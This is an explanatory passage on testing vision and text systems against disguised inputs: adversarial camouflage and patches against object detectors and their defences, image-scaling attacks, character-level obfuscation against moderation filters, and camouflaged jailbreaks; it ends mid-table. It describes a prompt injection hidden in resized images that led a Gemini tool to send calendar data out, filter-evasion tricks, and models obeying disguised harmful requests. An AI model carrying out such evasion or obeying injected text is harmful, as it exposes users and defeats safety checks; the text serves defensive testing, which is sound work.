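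Finally, the attacker prints the pattern, attaches it and films the result. Duan and colleagues photographed each object with a phone, computed the pattern, printed it and took 20 new photographs from various angles and distances. Printing weakened conventional attacks. In one scene PGD succeeded only with changes of 128/255, half the full brightness range, and in another it failed even at that size. The paper includes photographs of successful physical attacks with AdvCam but gives no success rate for the prints, so it shows that such attacks are possible but not how reliable they are.

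The range $T$ strongly affects whether a patch works from new views. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) optimised patches from a single view and tested them from many others. Patches made without expectation over transformation almost never worked from other views. Training with geometric changes (rotation, perspective, size) produced most of the improvement, while training with only blur, noise and compression left success close to zero. A tester who simulates physical conditions only by adding blur is therefore testing against a very weak attacker.

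### When the simulator gives no gradients

Optimising the pattern requires gradients, unlike choosing a surface, printing or filming. The gradient has to pass from the detector's score back through the rendered image to the pattern's colours, so both the detector and the renderer must be differentiable. Many realistic simulators are built on game engines, which produce images but not derivatives.

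CAMOU, a method for designing vehicle camouflage that Yang Zhang and colleagues presented in 2019, gets around this by training a second neural network to imitate the simulator and the detector together. Given a camouflage pattern, this stand-in predicts the score that the detector would assign to the painted vehicle. The attack follows the stand-in's gradient to a pattern with a lower predicted score, tests that pattern with the real simulator and detector, trains the stand-in on the result, and repeats. It needs only the outputs of the simulator and the detector, not their derivatives. The stand-in may be wrong about patterns unlike those it was trained on, so the method keeps returning to the simulator.

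A tester with a non-differentiable simulator should not conclude that a camouflage attack is impossible. The missing gradient is a limitation of the test equipment, and a real attacker may have better equipment.

### The Dual Attention Suppression attack

An attacker often doesn't know which model processes the camera's images. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, tried to make a vehicle camouflage that would transfer between models. They noted that different networks tend to rely on the same regions of an image to recognise an object, so their attack computes a map of those regions for one network and changes the paint until the map no longer concentrates on the car. To keep the camouflage looking natural, the attack starts from an ordinary picture, such as a smiling face, and penalises changes to the picture's edges most heavily, because people recognise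 things largely by their shape.

Wang and colleagues photographed cars in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, using 12,500 images to build the camouflage and 3,000 to test it. They built it with one network, ResNet-50, and tested it on four others. They also ran the method with its attacking term switched off, which leaves the car painted with nearly the original harmless picture. They did this to study the parts of their method, but it also serves as a control for the effect of an ordinary pattern.

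| Network | Accuracy, plain car | Harmless picture | Adversarial camouflage | Drop from plain car | Drop from harmless picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 74.36% | 59.87% | 39.86% | 34.5 points | 20.0 points |
| VGG-19 | 40.62% | 50.00% | 30.18% | 10.4 points | 19.8 points |
| ResNet-152 | 73.51% | 47.87% | 32.49% | 41.0 points | 15.4 points |
| DenseNet | 71.91% | 75.07% | 55.42% | 16.5 points | 19.7 points |

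The camouflage causes a similar drop in all four networks, 15 to 20 points, when compared with a car that carries a harmless picture. It looks four times as damaging to ResNet-152 as to VGG-19 when compared with a plain car, but most of the 41-point drop for ResNet-152 in that comparison came from painting any picture on the car.

For the physical test, Wang and colleagues stuck printed camouflage on a toy car and took 144 photographs, from eight directions, three camera angles and two distances in three settings. Accuracy fell from 58.33% to 31.94% on Inception-V3 and from 46.53% to 34.03% on DenseNet. The networks were already wrong about the undecorated toy in roughly half of the photographs, so counting every error as a successful attack would overstate the camouflage's effect. Among the detectors, Faster R-CNN's precision fell from 68.06% to 44.44%, but YOLOv5's fell only from 100% to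 92.36%. Results from a toy car are also weak evidence of how the camouflage would work on a full-sized car seen from across a road.

### Whether people find the disguise natural

A loss term for naturalness only measures distance from a reference picture, so people have to judge whether the result looks natural. Wang and colleagues asked 106 people online to score how natural rendered cars looked, from 1 to 10. The paper reports the results as percentages: 60.4% for its own camouflage and, for three other methods, 43.4% (MeshAdv), 40.6% (UPC) and 39.6% (CAMOU). It describes the first figure as the share of participants who found the camouflage natural-looking, but doesn't explain how a ten-point score became a yes or no. The figure could equally be an average score of 6.04 out of 10. The ranking is the same under either reading, but neither supports a claim that "60% of people were fooled".

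Participants also had to say what each camouflage depicted, choosing from the right class, six similar classes and "I cannot tell what it is". Wang and colleagues left CAMOU out of this task because its patterns don't depict anything. Participants answered correctly 49.6% of the time for the new camouflage, 36.6% for MeshAdv and 27.4% for UPC. Wang and colleagues don't report how many people would have recognised the unaltered starting picture, so we can't tell how much the attack had obscured it.

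Duan and colleagues showed 130 people one image at a time and asked whether it was "natural and realistic". In 1,953 answers, people accepted 80.7% of AdvCam's images, 77.3% of images altered by PGD with a budget of 16/255, and 19.0% of those with a conspicuous adversarial patch. AdvCam could therefore make large changes about as acceptable as small ones. However, the study included only successful attacks, all in digital form, and no unaltered photographs for comparison. AdvCam's 80.7% would be excellent if people accepted only 85% of ordinary photographs as natural, but if they accepted all of them, the changes would still make about one AdvCam image in five look unnatural.

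Neither study tests people in the situation where an attacker would have to fool them. Participants asked to judge naturalness look for oddities that a driver passing a stained stop sign is not looking for. The ratings are useful for comparing disguises, but if a threat model assumes that an attack must get past a guard, researchers need to test the attack on guards.

### Eleven defences against patches

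Most research on physical attacks concerns adversarial patches, which are printed patterns of limited size, and most defences try to find the patch and remove it. Zheng and colleagues compared 11 such defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attacks and 11 object detectors to make 94 types of patch, then pasted these onto photographs to produce 94,000 images. Their main measure was average precision for people, which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct, and is 100% for a perfect detector.

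Without a defence, the patches reduced average precision to 30.74% across the 11 detectors. The three best defences raised it to about 76%. Their worst results differed more, at 55.79% for NutNet, 46.93% for NAPGuard and 40.99% for PAD. PAD also needed about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for a car. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. How accurately a defence outlines the patch is therefore the wrong measure of how well it works, though some papers use it.

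The benchmark included patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as pictures of dogs. The table shows average precision for detecting people with two of these patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, and with two conspicuous ones.

| Patch | Appearance | No defence | SAC | NAPGuard | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | Conspicuous | 36.57% | 48.79% | 79.21% | 68.03% |
| AdvPatch | Conspicuous | 33.89% | 52.37% | 74.36% | 72.32% |
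| GNAP | Natural | 73.48% | 73.47% | 81.26% | 80.50% |
| DM-NAP | Natural | 71.23% | 71.42% | 74.01% | 81.32% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that the defences barely help against natural patches. SAC, which trains a network to outline patches, adds almost nothing in either case. But natural patches also do much less harm, so a defence has less to repair, and NutNet's final score is higher against them than against conspicuous ones. The table supports the conclusion that these defences often fail to recognise a natural patch, but it doesn't show that a natural patch is the attacker's best choice.

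Researchers had commonly blamed fine, high-frequency detail for these failures, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural and conspicuous patches. The two kinds differed in their overall statistical distribution. Conspicuous patches resemble one another and natural ones lie further away from them, so training a defence on conspicuous patches does not expose it to anything like the natural ones. Retraining three defences on the new collection raised average precision by a mean of 15.09 points. One case raised this mean considerably, with SAC going from 4.17% to 71.29% against a patch type absent from the training data. The median gain over the 21 combinations was about 8 points.

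The researchers also printed 30 patches and filmed them at 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90° to 90° and under five levels of light. Attacks grew weaker with distance and in brighter light. Defences did worst when the patch was within 30° of facing the camera, with average precision 30 to 50% lower than at other angles. PAD, one of the best defences on pasted patches, did worse than many others on the printed ones because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them.

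When Zheng and colleagues adapted the attacks to each defence, SAC was easy to bypass, while PAD and a defence called DIFFender held up better. They attribute this to PAD's complex segmentation model and DIFFender's randomness, which both make useful gradients difficult to compute. Gradient masking works the same way, so the result may partly reflect the attack's dependence on gradients, and an attacker who searches without them might do better.

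### One set of clothes against nine defences

A defence that looks for a patch of limited size may fail when the pattern is larger. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) first tested this with FNC, a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the network. At the usual patch size, average precision stayed above 53% with FNC, compared with 37.30% without it. When the patch was 1.5 times as wide and the attacker had adapted it to FNC, the defence no longer made a significant difference.

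Carrying a board larger than oneself attracts attention, so Zhang and colleagues covered a shirt and trousers with the pattern instead. They optimised it on a rendered, three-dimensional model of a person and shifted it randomly at each step so that it would tolerate errors in tailoring. To defeat several defences at once, they optimised one pattern against three versions of the Faster R-CNN detector: one undefended, one with adversarial training and one with FNC. Two people then wore the clothes and turned around in front of a camera. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector reported no sufficiently accurate box around the person with a confidence above 0.5.

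The table gives the attack success rates of three sets of clothes against some of the defences. The sets differ only in which detector they were designed for.

| Defence | Designed for the undefended detector | Designed for adversarial training | Designed for all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.09% | 67.97% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | 5.47% | 76.56% | 64.84% |
| IDBD (filters out busy regions) | 25.00% | 50.78% | 69.53% |
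| LGS (smooths sharp changes) | 28.12% | 78.91% | 82.81% |
| Jedi (finds busy regions and paints over them) | 78.91% | 83.59% | 87.50% |
| FNC | 95.31% | 46.88% | 98.44% |

A tester with only the first set would have concluded that adversarial training stops about 95% of attacks. The third set beat all nine defences in the study at least 64.84% of the time, although the researchers had optimised it against only two of them. This result is strong evidence that the defences share a weakness, and that testing each one separately with an old pattern would miss it.

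The defences ranked differently on rendered images and real clothes. Jedi was the strongest defence against the third pattern in rendered images, but ranked fifth of nine when people wore the pattern. Defences did best when the wearer stood side-on and little of the pattern was visible. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence.

Three features of the test limit what we can conclude from it about camouflage. The researchers deliberately dropped the constraint that the clothes should look natural, so a guard might well notice them. The reported percentages are consistent with about 128 video frames, and neighbouring frames of the same two people are not independent trials. Finally, the researchers tested random textures only on digitally rendered people. The undefended detector scored 88.52% on these textures and 0.03% on the adversarial pattern,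 so a busy pattern alone does not explain the attack's success. But SAC fell to 48.46% on the random textures, so that defence can make people in loud clothes harder to detect even when nobody is attacking. Filming the actors in ordinary clothes would have shown how many of the long-range failures in the physical test were ordinary missed detections. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the adversarially trained detector struggled at a distance because it is poor at finding small objects.

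### A reply from spectral analysis

Some of the same researchers later proposed a defence in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026). It splits each image into layers of fine, medium and coarse detail and blurs any region where the contrast in one of the layers is unusually strong. An attacker can avoid the blurring by keeping the pattern faint, so the researchers combine the method with an adversarially trained detector, which resists faint patterns well. The attacker then needs a pattern strong enough to fool the detector but weak enough to escape the blurring.

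They tested this with three attackers who knew the defence. Against a conspicuous patch, average precision was 90.04% when the attacker followed the gradient through the whole system, 88.00% when the attacker added a penalty for strong contrast, and 92.71% when the attacker kept all brightness values within a range too narrow to trigger the blurring. Without adversarial training, the third attack reduced average precision to 58.78%, which confirms that the blurring alone is not enough.

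With the combined defence, Faster R-CNN's average precision had a mean of 68.69% over two patch attacks and two clothing attacks, 21.73 points above the best earlier method. It dropped to 54.64% against AdvCaT, which uses clothes in a four-colour camouflage pattern, and a second detector, FCOS, reached only 31.77% against the same clothes. On a third detector, YOLOv8, an older defence did better against AdvCaT, with 60.42% compared with 53.07% for the combined defence. Limiting the colours makes the clothes look natural and also reduces the contrast that the combined defence relies on, so the best-disguised attack was also the most effective on two of the three detectors.

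The physical test was much easier. It used 192 frames for each of two attacks, taken from other researchers' videos of clothes designed to fool an undefended detector. The new defence scored 100%, but adversarial training alone scored 99.01% and 100%. The earlier clothing study had already shown that adversarial training stops such clothes but fails against clothes designed to beat it. These videos don't show how the new defence would perform against clothes designed to beat it.

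### The same patch seen from elsewhere

Filming every combination of distance and angle takes a long time and can be dangerous on a road, so testers often paste a digitally rotated and resized patch onto a photograph instead. Yuan and Zhang compared this shortcut with real photographs of a printed patch on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book, with about 305 photographs per scene. They also built AdvScene, which reconstructs the scene in three dimensions from ordinary photographs, attaches the patch to the object's surface and renders it from any position. The table shows how often the same patch fooled the classifier under each method.

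| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 50.02% | 58.55% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 57.66% | 31.71% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 59.85% | 0.00% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 44.47% | 63.74% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 47.19% | 53.40% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 55.60% | 61.63% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 13.89% | 42.17% |
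| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 8.33% | 34.79% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 51.72% | 45.96% |

The pasted patch greatly overstated the danger at close range and steep angles, where it predicted success in 60% of cases but the real patch almost never worked. A pasted patch can keep a front-facing appearance that a real one loses when the camera moves to the side. At over 3 metres, the pasted patch understated the danger.

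AdvScene's overall attack success rate is within one percentage point of the real-world rate, which the paper reports as 99.30% consistency. But that measure compares only averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. Beyond 3 metres, AdvScene overstated the success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points, so Yuan and Zhang restrict their main conclusions to shorter distances. This is a serious restriction for road signs, which cars have to recognise from much further away.

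After calibrating the method, they rendered 2,457 views of each of 87 scenes, including 28 from driving data. Attack success was generally highest near the view for which the attacker had optimised the patch and fell as the camera moved away. In driving scenes it fell unevenly because a car passes a sign on only one side. Larger patches worked better but also failed at steep angles and unsuitable distances.

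AdvScene doesn't vary the lighting. An ordinary reconstruction records colours as the camera captured them, including shadows and highlights. Changing the sun's position therefore requires a relightable model, which stores a surface's material separately from the light that falls on it. For camouflage on glossy car paint, lighting could matter as much as viewing angle.

Testing with a realistic picture of the patch still leaves out the rest of the product. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested published attacks against the traffic-sign recognition systems of commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against one function of one system, but they didn't generalise, and the overall success rate was much lower than academic tests had suggested. One probable reason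 is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they detect it, at least until the car has passed it.

When a car remembers the signs it detects, an attack's success rate per frame is not its success rate over a whole approach to the sign. Suppose a car captures ten frames of a stop sign, and a patch has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each. If the frames were independent, the patch would hide the sign in all ten only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, and a single detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. Real frames are not independent, so the true figure will differ. The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, since he may need to succeed only briefly.

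### Pictures that change when resized

Some disguised images exploit image resizing rather than using a pattern that confuses the model. Most vision systems shrink large pictures to a fixed size before passing them to the model, so an attacker can make a picture that shows one thing at full size and another after shrinking. Qixue Xiao and colleagues described this image-scaling attack in 2019.

A system might shrink pictures from 1,024 to 256 pixels a side by the nearest-neighbour method. From each block of 4 by 4 pixels, the software copies one pixel and discards the other 15, so only 65,536 of the original 1,048,576 pixels reach the model. An attacker who knows which pixels are copied can replace them with those of a second picture and leave the rest unchanged.

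A person looking at the full-size picture sees mostly the 15 pixels in 16 that haven't changed. If a white block (brightness 255) contains one black pixel (brightness 0), its average brightness is 15 × 255 / 16, or about 239, so from a normal distance the block looks very slightly grey. The model receives only the black pixel, so an attacker can control the model's entire input by changing 6.25% of the picture's pixels. The attacker needs no gradient, because the calculation doesn't involve the model, but does need to know the size and method of the reduction, or guess them by trying several.

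The attack works because the software discards pixels. If the software instead averages all 16 pixels in each block, the same picture gives the model a brightness of 239 where the attacker wanted 0, and the hidden picture almost disappears. To get 0, the attacker would have to blacken the entire block, which anyone could see. Methods between these two, such as bilinear and bicubic reduction, can also be vulnerable if they use only a few pixels per block.

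Robust accuracy doesn't measure vulnerability to this attack. The model may classify the small picture correctly, and adversarial training doesn't make it safer, because the hidden picture can be an ordinary photograph. A test that feeds the model pictures already at the right size skips resizing, which is the vulnerable step.

The attack became more useful once models could read text in pictures and act on it. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits demonstrated it on deployed products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool and web interface and Google Assistant, in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, and shrinking it revealed written instructions to the model, a form of prompt injection. In one demonstration, the command-line tool sent the user's calendar data to an outside address. This also depended on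 a setting that let the tool act without asking for confirmation. The demonstrations show that the attack can work on real products, but they don't measure how often it succeeds across users or settings.

A tester can check for the problem by saving the exact picture the model receives and comparing it with the one the user uploaded. If the two show different things, the resizing is at fault, whatever the model does next. Users can make the same comparison if the system shows them the reduced picture before the model acts on it.

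### Running a test

For example, to test whether a painted pattern can hide a car from a car park's cameras, the tester should design the pattern for the system actually in use, including any defence. The same pattern should then appear in every photograph, because a real attacker couldn't repaint the car between them.

The tester photographs the car from every direction and distance at which the cameras might see it. Eight directions, three distances and three kinds of light (direct sun, an overcast sky and the car park's lamps at night) make 72 combinations. Reporting results for each direction, distance and kind of light is better than reporting only the total, because a pattern that works 30% of the time overall may always work against the entrance camera and never against the others. If the cameras produce video, the tester should also record whole passes through the entrance and count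 how many cars the system misses from start to finish.

Each combination needs three photographs: the car in plain paint, the car with an ordinary pattern and the car with the adversarial one. The ordinary pattern should have similar colours and contrast, and the harmless picture from which the attacker started is a good choice. The following results are invented:

| Finish | Missed, out of 72 | Share |
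|---|---|---|
| Plain paint | 4 | 6% |
| Ordinary pattern | 18 | 25% |
| Adversarial pattern | 47 | 65% |

Yuan and Zhang define attack gain as the failure rate with the patch minus the rate without it. Here the gain is 60 points compared with plain paint and 40 compared with the ordinary pattern. The operator needs both numbers. The second measures what the attacker's optimisation achieved, while the difference between them, about 19 points before rounding, means that the cameras also lose track of delivery vans more often when they carry ordinary artwork.

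For the human ratings, the tester mixes photographs of the adversarial car with photographs of plain and ordinarily decorated cars, as a baseline for what people call natural. The raters should resemble whoever might intervene, in this case the attendants. It helps to ask what they noticed before asking whether anything looked odd, because the second question makes them suspicious. With 100 raters, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish a good disguise from a poor one but not to rank two good ones.

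## Testing with disguised text

An attacker can disguise text in two ways. One is to alter the spelling so that people can still read the message but software struggles with it. This interferes with the step in which software turns characters into units it can process. The other is to spell every word correctly but hide the purpose, for example by presenting a dangerous request as an engineering exercise. That step then works normally, and the software fails later, when it has to determine what the writer wants. A filter may handle one disguise well and the other badly, so each needs its own test.

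### How altered spelling causes errors

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser divides it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and the model receives a number for each one. A common word such as "password" may be a single token. If a phisher writes "passw0rd", the tokeniser has to break it into fragments whose numbers have little connection with the original word, though a person barely notices the difference.

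Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured this effect with random errors. At the same error rate, changing characters disturbed the sequence of tokens 4 to 10 times as much as deleting whole words. For nine models that represent the meaning of sentences, the loss of quality closely followed

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = e^{-k\varepsilon}$$

where $\rho(\varepsilon)$ is the model's score when a share $\varepsilon$ of the words or characters is corrupted. The decay rate $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 for deleted words and between 5.68 and 8.70 for changed characters. With a tenth of the words missing, the models therefore keep about 86% of their score, but with a tenth of the characters changed they keep only 42 to 57%. The second range is wide partly because the models use different tokenisers, so a disguise that hardly affects one model may do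 serious damage to another.

Ordinary users discover such disguises by trial and error. Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2023), in *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks*, describe a TikTok search for "self-harm" that led to a support contact. The same search with one letter replaced by a digit returned videos. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) gives an example in which a user's message on the gaming platform appeared only as a row of hash marks. The user then sent "what's your" and "n@me" as separate messages.

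### Hate-speech filters in 2018

In *All You Need is "Love"* (2018), Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues rebuilt seven published hate-speech classifiers and attacked each in six ways. The table shows how two of the classifiers scored before and after training on altered text. The scores are F1 for hateful messages, which combines the share of hateful messages that were flagged with the share of flagged messages that were hateful. A perfect classifier scores 1.

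| Change to the hateful text | Character-based | After training | Word-based | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Letters swapped within words | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Digits in place of letters | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Spaces inserted into words | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Common words added | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
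| Words typical of harmless messages added | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The word-based classifier has a list of known words and treats everything else as the same "unknown" word. Removing the spaces turns a whole message into one unknown word, so training on it can help only if exactly the same message appears later. The character-based classifier uses short runs of letters, most of which stay intact without the spaces. Added words mislead both classifiers, much as innocent words mislead a spam filter.

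The researchers then combined two of the attacks by removing all the spaces and adding the word "love". The five word-based classifiers' scores dropped to 0.01 or below, and the two character-based classifiers' scores dropped from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55. The attack also worked on Perspective, Google's commercial service for scoring how toxic a comment is. Nine insulting sentences that had scored between 0.88 and 0.99 now scored between 0.15 and 0.37. Perspective labelled comments scoring below 0.40 as unlikely to be toxic.

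Those nine sentences came from a study by Hosseini and colleagues, who in 2017 had lowered the sentences' scores to 0.20 or less by adding typing errors and punctuation. When Gröndahl and colleagues repeated the edits, the scores were between 0.38 and 0.94, presumably because Google had updated the service. A tester who used only the 2017 edits would have seen a large improvement and missed the new weakness.

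The study also examined false alarms. Four of five classifiers flagged 60 to 77% of rude messages that were labelled as not hateful. The fifth flagged only 11%, because it didn't recognise over 40% of the words in an average sentence and had learned to associate unknown words with harmless messages. Inserting a swear word into "You are great" raised Perspective's score from 0.03 to 0.82.

### Thirty tests of word camouflage

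Later classifiers use the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and break unfamiliar words into fragments instead of discarding them. In *Camouflage Is All You Need* (2024), Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues tested three transformers: BERT, an encoder that analyses a text as a whole; Pythia, a decoder that predicts text one token at a time; and mBART, which combines an encoder with a decoder. The models had to recognise offensive tweets and false claims about COVID-19.

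The researchers picked out each text's most important words and disguised them at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 replaces letters, mainly vowels, with similar-looking symbols. Level 2 adds consonants, letters from other alphabets and punctuation inside words. Level 3 makes more of all these changes and also rearranges syllables. At each level, the researchers disguised either 15% or 65% of the words in a text, and they did this to 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the texts. These combinations make 30 tests, in addition to the original one.

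The table shows each model's macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the two classes) on plain text and the percentage by which that score fell under camouflage. The last column shows the results of a check with AugLy, a Meta tool that alters randomly chosen words.

| Model and task | Plain text | Average loss | Largest loss | Loss with AugLy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, offensive tweets | 0.778 | 8% | 14% | 10% |
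| Pythia, offensive tweets | 0.719 | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| mBART, offensive tweets | 0.744 | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| BERT, false claims | 0.968 | 12% | 21% | 9% |
| Pythia, false claims | 0.938 | 10% | 16% | 7% |
| mBART, false claims | 0.957 | 15% | 26% | 9% |

No type of model was consistently the most robust. In five of the six rows, disguising 65% of the words at the easiest level did more damage than disguising 15% at the hardest, so an attacker gains more from disguising many words simply than from disguising a few elaborately. The share of texts that are disguised reveals little about the disguise itself. If a classifier gets 90% of plain texts right and 50% of disguised ones, its overall accuracy is still 86% when a tenth of the texts are disguised, which mostly hides its weakness on those texts.

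The researchers next trained new versions of the models with disguises in 10 to 100% of the training texts, either fixed in advance or generated during training. This worked well for false claims. With fixed disguises in 75% of the training texts, BERT's average loss fell from 12% to 2%, and its score on plain text fell only from 0.968 to 0.952. For offensive tweets, the BERT version with the smallest average loss (5%) did worse on plain text, scoring 0.753.

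Some versions failed completely. BERT's plain-text score fell to 0.419 for tweets when every training text had a fixed disguise, and Pythia's fell to 0.344 for false claims when every text had a fresh one. A model that gives every text the same label gets zero for one of the two classes, so its macro F1 can't exceed 0.5. Percentage losses can make such a model look robust. One version of Pythia lost only 1% on average under camouflage, but its plain-text score was just 0.431. Tables of percentage losses should therefore include plain-text scores.

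Tests with AugLy showed that the recovery was partly specific to the disguises used in training. For the BERT version whose average loss on false claims fell from 12% to 2%, the loss with AugLy fell only from 9% to 7%. After training, one version of mBART lost 7% instead of 10% on the researchers' own disguises for tweets, but its loss with AugLy rose from 7% to 15%.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

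Large language models handle broken-up words much better than these classifiers. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, gave models school mathematics problems with every character as a separate token. The share of problems solved fell from 95.6% to 93.0% for Qwen3-32B, and from 58.9% to 24.0% for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) traces this tolerance to the stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions, since models that hadn't yet had this training produced garbled text. A tester therefore shouldn't assume that a moderation filter has the same tolerance as a chatbot built on the same base model.

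The models did worse when noise was added. Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible characters after each visible one, a trick they propose for stopping exam candidates from pasting questions into a chatbot. With one invisible character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%, but a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three, they scored 70.6% and 2.2%, respectively. Telling the Qwen3 model to remove the noise before answering raised its accuracy with one invisible character to 72.8%, so a system that cleans its input may do much better than the model alone. These tests measure comprehension, and a model that understands a disguised message may still misjudge it.

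In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that judgement directly in Chinese. They split characters into their visible parts or replaced parts with similar shapes from other scripts, then asked 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to classify both the original and the altered text. Across 176,916 pairs, the share of harmful messages missed rose by 6.1 percentage points and the share of other messages wrongly called harmful rose by 4.7. Only 75.7% of the decisions that were right on the original text stayed right on the altered text.

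The benchmark also separates the words that make a message harmful, such as an insult or the name of its target, from the words around them.

| Part altered | Correct decisions kept | Rise in false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Key words only | 77.3% | 5.1 points |
| Surrounding words only | 81.6% | 4.8 points |

Altering the surrounding words caused almost as many extra false alarms as altering the key words, which suggests that the models partly treat odd writing itself as a sign of harm. Adding a warning about deliberately altered characters to the prompt barely helped. On text with characters from other scripts, it raised the share of correct decisions that the models kept from 76.2% to 77.6%.

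Models lost 24.3% of their correct decisions when the text was disguised, but overall accuracy fell by only 5 points. In the benchmark's smaller panel, models were right about 65% of the time on original text. At that rate, the lost decisions alone would have lowered accuracy by about 16 points, so many wrong answers must have become right. Models may be unstable on borderline messages, and running the original text twice would show how many decisions change without any disguise. The labels are also uncertain. Before the two annotators settled their differences, their agreement was only 0.333 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

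### Harmful requests in ordinary words

A camouflaged jailbreak hides a dangerous aim or omission in normally spelled text, so a filter can't detect it by looking for odd spelling. *Behind the Mask* (Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 500 requests to test whether language models recognise these jailbreaks. Of the requests, 400 are design tasks from seven areas of engineering and science, with the danger hidden in the specifications, and the other 100 are harmless. The researchers drafted the harmful requests with a language model over several turns of conversation, then selected from the results.

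Each request went to three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B), and a larger one, GPT-4o, graded the answers. It gave six scores out of 20 and a seventh for how far the model had complied, from full rejection to full obedience. The table shows the range of the three models' averages on three of the scores. A higher score means a safer answer in every row, including the last.

| Score out of 20 | Camouflaged requests | Harmless requests |
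|---|---|---|
| Awareness of danger | 12.15–12.34 | 18.58–18.71 |
| Safeguards in the answer | 9.62–9.81 | 18.81–18.99 |
| Potential for harm | 8.86–9.21 | 19.94–19.96 |

According to the paper, each of the three models fully obeyed 377 of the 400 camouflaged requests (94.25%), fully refused 23 and gave no partial answers. Identical counts from three different developers' models would be remarkable, so someone should check the individual grades before relying on the figure. The models probably did comply with most of the requests, but compliance alone doesn't show that an answer would help someone cause harm.

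The requests may also not all deserve refusal. One is a fairly ordinary aircraft-design task whose listed dangers include accidental crashes, and an engineer might have good reason to ask for help with it. The harmful requests are also much more technical than the harmless ones, so, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, the gap in answer quality may partly reflect harder questions. GPT-4o's grades were sometimes unreliable. It gave 5 out of 20 for safeguards to a harmless story about a robot helping a gardener, because the story contained no technical safety measures.

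The benchmark is also a static attack set, so a model trained on its 400 published requests may refuse them but answer new ones with the same aim. Each test is a single message, so the benchmark doesn't cover a user who adapts by rephrasing a refused request.

### Building a test set

Suppose a developer wants to test an online game's chat filter for harassment. They collect 100 harassing messages and 100 harmless ones of similar length and subject, then disguise copies of all 200 with the same alterations at the same rate. They compare the filter's decisions on each copy and its original to see what the disguise changed. The harmless copies show whether the filter responds to a message's meaning or only to its appearance.

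The disguise must preserve the meaning, so people who haven't seen the originals should write out what each altered message says and decide whether it is harassment. The tester might show each message to ten players and keep it if at least eight read it correctly. If players can't read a message, it matters little that the filter can't, because the insult hasn't reached them. Gröndahl and colleagues relied on earlier psychological research for evidence of readability and didn't test any readers. Wang and colleagues tested readers, who identified the original character in 99.13% of 1,144 attempts. However, the readers saw one character at a time, and a whole message of altered characters may be harder to follow in a fast-moving chat.

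The tester also needs to try several levels of severity, because damage doesn't always grow steadily. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) replaced characters with near-identical ones from other alphabets to get machine-written text past a detector. The detector missed 13% of texts with 5% of characters replaced, 32% with 10%, and 41% with either 20% or 30%. Testing only at 30% would not have shown how much an attacker can achieve with far fewer changes.

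The tester should withhold one disguise from the developers until the final test. If there are four disguises, the developers can train and tune the filter on the other three. Holding out random messages from all four wouldn't test the filter on an unfamiliar disguise, because its training would have included every one. The AugLy results show how much of an apparent improvement can depend on familiar disguises.

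Tests of hidden intent need similar controls. Each harmful request should have a legitimate counterpart that is equally technical and detailed. Without these counterparts, a model that refuses every difficult engineering question would get an excellent score. A specialist should also confirm that a full answer to the harmful request would help with the harmful aim.

A filter can take the same shortcut with spelling by blocking everything that looks odd. Huertas-García and colleagues' 2023 detector finds camouflaged words in several languages with an F1 of about 0.88, but blocking all odd spelling would also block gamers who write this way for fun and people who mix scripts or make typing errors. In the following invented results, filter A blocks any message with unusual spelling and checks the rest normally, while filter B tries to decode each message.

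| Messages (100 of each) | Blocked by filter A | Blocked by filter B |
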